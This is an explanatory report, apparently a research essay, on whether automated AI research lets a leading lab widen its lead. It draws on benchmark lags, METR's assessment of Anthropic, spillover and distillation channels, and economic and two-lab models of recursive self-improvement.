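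The exact order at the top is often uncertain. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but Epoch's plausible scores for GPT-5.2 range from about 151 to 161. It is safer to conclude that the leading developers have stayed within a few months of one another than to say who led in a given week.

Anthropic joined the contest for first place in 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models using a separate index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 60, in a mid-June snapshot of that index.

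### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

The companies in the table mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the companies' own services. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, which is slightly longer. The gap in Epoch's scores also grew, from about 7 points to 8, but this does not help confirm that the lag widened, because the scores shifted between the two reports. Epoch originally described 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but that gap is less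 than 3 points in the later scores.

Open-weight models are further behind in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimated lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (September). The UK's AI Security Institute had reported a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

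Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the gap between Chinese and American models is similar to the gap between open-weight and closed ones. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

These lags depend on whether one counts forward from the leader's model or back from the follower's. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and no Chinese or open-weight model among those Epoch AI lists clearly reached that level until April 20, 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. GPT-5's lead therefore lasted more than eight months. Counting back from Kimi K2.6 gives a lag of only five months, because the American frontier jumped past 151.6 in a single release, Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. Counting back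 measures how long ago the frontier passed the follower's level, but when the follower's model comes out, no one yet knows how long the follower will take to reach the current frontier.

The Artificial Analysis figures show the same problem. yaroslavvb estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

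The lead, counted backwards from each release, has risen and fallen without a steady trend. By Epoch's scores, it was about three months when Alibaba released a Qwen3 model in July 2025, seven and a half months when DeepSeek released V3.2 in December, and five months for Kimi K2.6. Much of this variation comes from the timing of releases.

Moonshot tried again to reach the frontier on July 16, 2026, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose the tests, so the results are weaker evidence than an outside index, but they still suggest that a Chinese company was close enough to beat the best American models at some tasks.

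### Models that companies hold back

Public models show only part of a company's position. OpenAI, for example, solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released. Public scores understate the lead if the leader keeps its best model for its own researchers while followers release everything they have, and overstate it if a follower holds back a stronger model.

Anthropic let METR, the evaluation group, publish scores for some unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of these models had the same dates as public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Anthropic has recently gained about 29 points a year on that scale, so the difference amounts to a small hidden lead of about three weeks. But dprkay took the matching dates to mean that each unreleased model came from the same original training as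 its public counterpart, and a company may be much further ahead with an entirely new model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's pace of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made one large jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace.

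### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on how fast a leading company is improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment's methods. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

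METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
| Anthropic's models on its version of the index | 1.9 |
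| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The low end of the range is close to no speed-up, so the result depends on both the method of analysis and chance variation in the scores.

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, and the true figure would be nearer 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The other developers' scores would then be a poor guide to real capability, and including them could hide some of the acceleration.

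After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) suggested another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread. Anthropic may simply have begun to use, on a large scale, the training methods that OpenAI had adopted a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it took the lead. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled and Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

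Good evidence supports the timing of the first doubling. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. AI agents were too weak at the time to cause a doubling, so a large speed-up can happen without them. METR also accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

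If Anthropic adopted a better training method late, its progress should continue at the new, faster rate, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's scores have so far risen in a roughly straight line since the change, but the data points are few and noisy. dprkay's attempt to fit the scores is also consistent with both explanations, since the scores match a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

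METR's own guess, which it called substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. By that estimate, if Anthropic is improving twice as fast as before, it would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

AI also could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

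Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR employee on the project had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work.

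In August, Anthropic stated publicly only that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, considered that figure more likely to be too high than too low, and added that the company might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

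METR has published no comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google, so it is hard to tell whether AI is lengthening Anthropic's lead or speeding up all the leading companies alike.

### From more code to faster progress

Most other figures measure how much work AI does inside a company, and work can increase much more than the resulting progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

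Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold increase means for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions. If agents write longer code for the same job, for instance, the true gain is smaller. Even a researcher who is twice as productive may have to wait for computers to run experiments.

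In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity.

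By one of those measures, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this counts how long the agents run, in eight-hour units, and not what they produce. A researcher who starts three agents on the same problem and throws away two of the answers triples the agent time without tripling the research.

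The second account, from November, is more informative because it includes success rates. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for users.

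Doubling an AI agent's success rate can more than quadruple the time it saves. Suppose that a task would take a researcher three hours, and that explaining it to an agent and checking the answer takes half an hour. At a success rate of 23 percent, the researcher saves an average of 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.19 hours per task. At 46 percent, the saving is 0.88 hours. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the researcher always notices the failure. An unnoticed error could waste more time than the agent saves.

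The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest use reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI does not have to pay its own list prices, but a smaller rival that rents the same model does, so equally good AI may cost followers more than leaders.

Outside tests of public models also suggest that the skills AI research needs are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks, so the scores might not show a real acceleration.

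### How followers catch up

A follower can catch up through its own research or through spillovers from the leader. The index measures only their combined effect, so it is hard to estimate how much each contributes.

Rivals can directly study and build on published papers and open-weight models, and can also learn from them which approaches are worth trying. Google passed the score of OpenAI's o1 after 15 weeks, whereas Anthropic, if nostalgebraist is right, took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of large-scale training for reasoning. These figures give a rough range for how long a method takes to spread between leading companies, but neither isolates what the follower learned from the leader.

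Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, secrecy protects some of its lead, but we can't tell from the redactions how many months. The company may have had other reasons to be careful, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Researchers who change companies can spread the same knowledge without publication. They know which ideas failed as well as which worked, and failures rarely appear in papers. None of the measured lags separates the effect of these moves from the others.

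A rival's researchers can use the leader's best public model to write code and plan experiments, as Alpöge of Anthropic did when working with OpenAI's models on fluid equations. The two pairs of Anthropic models with matching dates suggest that a follower using the public version might sometimes have tools only three weeks behind the leader's. But having access to a model does not mean using it on the same scale. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

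Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a leader's model many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. This can copy some of the leader's skills even if the follower doesn't know how the leader taught them. Distillation works only with models that the follower can query, so a leader can limit it by keeping its best model private and forgoing the revenue from selling access to it.

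One sign of how much followers gain from all these channels is how little computing power they need to match a level another developer has already reached. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train some of the models on its index, which allows two comparisons.

| First model | Later model with a similar score | Time between them | Later model's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 3 months | About one-eighth |
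| Grok 4 (147.4) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 6.6 months | About 1/86 |

The first comparison is more reliable. Epoch labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI seems to have used an unusually large amount of computing power for the model's score. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher with about an eighth of the computing power, although that estimate is also speculative.

Some of the saving must come from the followers' own ideas, since DeepSeek and Moonshot also do original research. Models with similar scores on an index may also differ in ways the tests don't measure. But if a follower can match a three-month-old model with an eighth of the computing power, a leader has to keep improving to stay ahead, because everyone else can soon reach its current level with much less computing power.

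## Models of whether a lead in automated AI research compounds

Suppose that two labs improve their AI along exactly the same path, with one lab three months behind, and that neither learns anything from the other. The time lead stays at three months however fast the labs go, but the capability lead is three units if they gain one unit a month and six if they gain two. Roughly,

capability lead = time lead × pace

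A leader can therefore pull further ahead in capability without gaining a day on its rival.

### What faster progress does to a lead

If progress keeps accelerating, a lead of a few months can become a very large lead in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as growth in which AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real system can reach infinite capability, but the early part of such a curve shows what would happen to a lead. In an invented example, the leader's capability after t months is 12/(12 − t), and the follower is three months behind on the same curve.

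| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 11 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4 |

By month 11 the leader is four times as capable as the follower, although the follower will reach the leader's month-11 level three months later. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) warns that an intelligence explosion could make modest capability leads decisive, and this arithmetic is enough to justify the warning. But a lead is decisive only if the leader can use those three months to do something the follower cannot undo.

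The example assumes that each lab speeds up when its own AI becomes good enough to help. If both labs can buy the same tool, they speed up on the same day. A leader that is three units ahead when both labs go from one unit a month to two is still three units ahead, but the follower can now cover that distance in six weeks instead of three months. The same doubling of pace can double the capability lead or halve the time lead, depending on whether the leader keeps its best tools to itself.

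Spillovers can limit a lead that the labs' own research would otherwise widen. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the leader gains one unit a month, while the follower gains half a unit from its own research and closes a tenth of the gap. The gap settles at five units, where the follower learns another half unit a month from the leader and so keeps pace. The leader is then five months ahead. If AI doubles the output of both labs' research, the gap settles at ten units, but the leader is still five months ahead. If instead the leader becomes more secretive, so that the follower can close only a twentieth of the gap each month, the lead grows to ten months.

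A follower that depends on spillovers has less to learn from the leader as it catches up. In Gan's calibration, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any country's lead.

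Gan also shows that a time lead can shrink while the capability gap stays the same. If two countries agree to pause AI development but keep adding chips, a follower that secretly broke the agreement could use those chips to catch up faster. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months to reach the leader's frozen level, down from 12.

To lengthen its time lead, a leader must pass through each level of capability faster than the follower later does. This requires an advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level, such as more chips or better researchers. Better AI alone is not enough, because the follower will have equally good AI at that level.

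### When AI progress sustains itself

Better AI can do more research, research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

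Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input.

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1 percent more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when training a model to a given level takes half as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.

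A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (a coefficient of about 6.5). This estimate comes from the effect of using more computing power in training, on the assumption that better algorithms help in the same way.

The effect of capability on research effort is the least certain of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per index point. One extra point then brings 15 percent more effort, which raises efficiency by 15 percent, which adds about one more point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made research 15 percent more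 productive.

They estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9 percent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in spring 2026. A 9 percent gain compounded over 16 points comes to about four times.

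At 9 percent, each extra point leads to a little under 0.6 of another point, which leads to about 0.3 of another, and so on, so a permanent one-point gain from more chips eventually grows to about 2.3 points. Because a loop too weak to sustain itself can more than double the effect of an outside improvement, METR's finding that Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as before does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself.

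### How firm the threshold is

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. It also measures help with human tasks, which are only part of research. For both reasons, the true average was probably below 9 percent.

But an average doesn't show whether the effect of each point has risen recently. If the first eight points had made researchers 30 percent more productive and the last eight had tripled their productivity, the total would be about the same, but each of the last eight would have raised productivity by almost 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

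The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown, and the published estimates disagree. The table shows the formula's results under three sets of assumptions.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
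| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

The tenfold figure, which comes from one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, would put 9 percent above the threshold. The fivefold figure is hypothetical, but research effort may well be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable when progress starts to accelerate.

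### Chips, people and data

The loop may also weaken as it runs, because better AI increases only some of the things that research needs. The most debated bottleneck is the supply of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster than the lab can test them, most of the extra ideas have to wait. Studies of how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips have been inconclusive. Some algorithms also help mainly in very large training runs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips might discover them and gain little.

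If AI cannot do some part of the research, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, people become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI progress feeds back into research. AI can learn to do a larger share of the tasks, or it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Doing more work per chip is like having more automated researchers, but adding researchers does not help with a task that none of them can do.

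A lack of good data could slow progress too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering poor text out of training data probably gives a one-time gain, but AI may be able to keep producing new practice problems for later models.

If AI can improve only part of the process, growth may speed up briefly and then slow. Suppose training has two steps, each costing 50, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's cost tenfold reduces the total from 100 to 55, but a second tenfold cut reduces it only to 50.5.

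METR found a similar pattern in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents' early improvements were cheap, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. This is one narrow task, and AI agents have been improving quickly, but it shows why a lab may not be able to keep increasing its research output just by adding computing power.

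An acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI may become much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but improve less at messier work. A leader's capability advantage would then be large in programming and mathematics and much smaller elsewhere.

### From revenue to more chips

The three-number condition assumes a fixed supply of chips. In practice, a company with a better AI system can earn more revenue, buy more chips and use them to train a still better system. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that it can produce self-sustaining acceleration even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone. They think the revenue loop already operates within individual AI companies.

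Extra chips, unlike better AI, can lengthen a time lead because a follower with fewer chips takes longer to pass through the same level of capability. Suppose the leader needs one month to gain each unit of capability, and the follower starts three months behind and needs 1.2 months per unit. The leader gains 12 units in 12 months and the follower takes 14.4 months, so the lag grows from three months to 5.4.

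But the leader in capability does not necessarily have the most chips. Outside investors, not customers, provide most of the money AI labs spend, so a company that is behind can keep up if investors believe in it. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast of which company would lead at the end of the year, ranked xAI last of five companies on average, yet xAI had just raised $20 billion. The forecast ranked Google first for computing power, and Google can also pay for chips out of its other businesses. The loop is weaker still if most of the benefit goes to customers, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI companies' revenue is probably only a small share of the value they create.

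### Two labs that learn from each other

Most models of self-improving AI have a single developer, so they cannot show whether the gap between rivals grows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) allows for several developers. A lab's own gain is how much an extra unit of its capability raises its later research productivity, counting only improvements that survive testing and make it into the next AI system. Hardening is how much an extra unit of capability makes further progress more difficult. A single lab's improvements build on one another if its own gain exceeds hardening. When there are several labs, each also has a cross gain from its rivals' improvements.

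The following derivation applies Burtsev's equation to two labs and does not come from the paper. Suppose that Alder and Birch are equal AI labs, that improvements help research without delay, and that outside inputs stay fixed. Let v be their common pace, g the own gain, k the cross gain and s the hardening. If Alder is a small distance x above the labs' shared path and Birch is a distance y above it, then

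rate of change of x = v[(g − s)x + ky]

rate of change of y = v[(g − s)y + kx]

Adding the two equations gives the change in the labs' combined position, and subtracting them gives the change in the gap:

rate of change of (x + y) = v(g + k − s)(x + y)

rate of change of (x − y) = v(g − k − s)(x − y)

The industry accelerates if g + k is greater than s. The capability gap grows only if g − k is greater than s, which is harder to satisfy. Spillovers speed up both labs, but they help the follower more because it has more to learn.

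The time lead is the gap divided by the pace. The gap grows at the rate v(g − k − s) and the pace at v(g + k − s), so the time lead's growth rate is the difference, −2kv. Between equal labs, the time lead therefore shrinks if there are any spillovers and stays constant if there are none, no matter how strongly AI speeds up research.

The table gives growth rates per unit of progress, with hardening at 1.

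| Own gain | Cross gain | Pace | Capability lead | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

With an own gain of 1.1 and a cross gain of 0.3, progress accelerates while the gap shrinks. By the time the labs have advanced one unit, their pace is 49 percent higher and the gap is 18 percent smaller. Raising the own gain to 1.5 makes the capability lead grow even as the time lead shrinks, so the leader would appear to be pulling away on test scores but losing ground in months. Lowering the own gain to 0.8 means that neither lab could keep accelerating alone, but the two together can.

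These results hold only for small gaps between otherwise equal labs. If Alder has more chips or gets more research out of the same AI, it can lengthen its time lead despite spillovers.

In Burtsev's main model, hardening also increases as AI approaches the limit of current methods, so any acceleration eventually ends. The leader gets close to the limit first and slows down, which lets the follower close the capability gap. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another acceleration.

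The length of a development cycle also limits how fast gains compound. If a gain grows 1.5-fold each time it passes through a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the lab does within each cycle. A lab with shorter cycles therefore has an advantage that its rivals cannot match by doing more research.

Burtsev compares three hypothetical industries. In the closed one, the leading lab's own gain just equals hardening, the other labs' gains are lower, and little knowledge passes between them. In the open one, every lab is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, but the labs learn a great deal from one another. The third has competing blocs of countries that spend more on research but learn from one another slowly and unequally. The table shows when the first lab reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how much longer it takes until a lab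 reaches superintelligence. Burtsev places AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence four-fifths of the way.

| Industry | Research effort | Delay before improvements help | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open industry | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 8.97 | 4.45 |

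The open industry gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest although it makes the least effort, while in the closed industry the gap between labs gradually widens. These results are illustrations, and Burtsev chose all the inputs, including the overall timescale and the labs' effort. If firms expected rivals to copy everything, they might invest much less than 80 percent of the normal amount, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which heavy imitation pushes growth towards zero.

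### The case for compounding

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion predict how fast AI will improve, not who will stay ahead. To predict who would lead, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranked five companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research. Google had the best average, and Anthropic ranked last for both data and computing power. FutureSearch still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026, because it expected the best feedback loop in AI research to be "decisive".

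FutureSearch's best evidence was that Anthropic already had the best model while having the least data. This suggests that people and research methods can make up for shortages of other resources, and followers may still lack this advantage when they reach the same level. But FutureSearch ranked Anthropic first for talent as well as for automation. If Anthropic stays ahead, it will be hard to tell whether its AI or its staff is the reason.

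The argument in GovAI's paper is based on the number of researchers. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but a company could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an AI researcher in parallel. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26 percent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

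The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their predictions earlier after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic improve 1.7 times as fast. In their most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent.

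They now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their best argument is that the forecast does not depend on further acceleration, since extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending researchers' own reports of their productivity, however, gives mid-2028.

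Neither date shows that the leader's time lead will grow. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training such a system and perhaps the finished model. Stealing the finished model would immediately bring China to the leader's level, however large the lead had been.

### What a doubling of pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers far more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

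1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. They would need to improve exactly three times as fast if the two sources had contributed equally before.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not speed up, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about 6 to 9 times. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra widens this to 4 to 9 times.
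3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

Cotra compares a tenfold boost to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar boost, about 12 times, from the company's internal models. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

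By the same calculation, if algorithms and computing power had contributed equally, a second doubling of the overall pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as they originally did. The researchers' boost would then have to be 49 times, compared with nine for the first doubling, before allowing for the easy ideas running out. That may be possible if the boost is growing about tenfold a year and continues to do so.

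Cotra's estimate also does not clearly pass the threshold set by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic recently gained 29 points on its own index in a year. If a tenfold boost arose over such a year, each point added about 8 percent to the work done, on average, and less to total research effort. The comparison is rough because the two indexes may not use the same scale, and the latest points may have added much more than the average.

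Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers each stage of the loop separately. The evidence that better AI greatly increases the amount of research work is now much stronger than Davidson expected, and there is some evidence that a given amount of research produces more progress than he had thought. But there is little evidence about whether extra work can keep helping when experimental chips are scarce. Anthropic's doubling counts against the extreme view that extra work barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but it does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

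### The case for limits, and where experts part

IFP, a think tank, points out in a 2026 policy report that fully automating AI research might only maintain the current pace of progress. Its best argument, which is close to Cotra's third step, is that a lab needs more and more research to avoid slowing down as ideas become harder to find, and automation may supply only that extra research. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests of its Mythos models did. The two results are compatible if Anthropic sped up while the industry's best scores kept rising at the same rate.

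Imitation can limit leads even if progress accelerates, and it is probably one reason DeepSeek could match a recent Claude model so cheaply. But this might change if leaders stop releasing their strongest models. IFP warns of a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use. In the two-lab model, such secrecy reduces the cross gain and can preserve a time lead, but it cannot lengthen one between equal labs.

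Experts have trouble settling the question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. The report describes four ways automation could go. The last column of the table gives the likely result for a leader, which is inferred from each model and is not a finding of the workshop.

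| Model | What happens | Likely result for a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI automates more and more research, and the gains compound | Capability lead grows quickly unless spillovers are strong |
| Fizzle | AI automates more and more research, but each advance is harder to find | Capability lead shrinks as progress slows |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI cannot do set the overall pace | Lead depends on the people and equipment that do those tasks |
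| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Lead depends partly on having the best researchers |

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle the argument, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. Likewise, rapid automation of research tasks may be the start of an explosion, or may show only that AI is finishing the tasks that are easiest to describe and check.

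METR's assessment of Anthropic, made more than a year after the workshop, makes the most sceptical view of AI's usefulness in research harder to hold. Forecasts from August 2025 now look cautious as well. In a pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8 percent. But the assessment does not settle the disagreement about later bottlenecks, since a bottleneck that begins at five times the old pace would not show up at twice the old pace.

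Measuring how fast AI improves also cannot show whether leads compound, because in the two-lab model own gain and cross gain both speed up the industry, but own gain widens the capability gap and cross gain narrows it. Burtsev lists the transfer of improvements between organisations among the quantities that researchers still need to measure. Researchers could start by recording how long each new training method takes to reach a second company, and whether that time falls as AI does more of the research.
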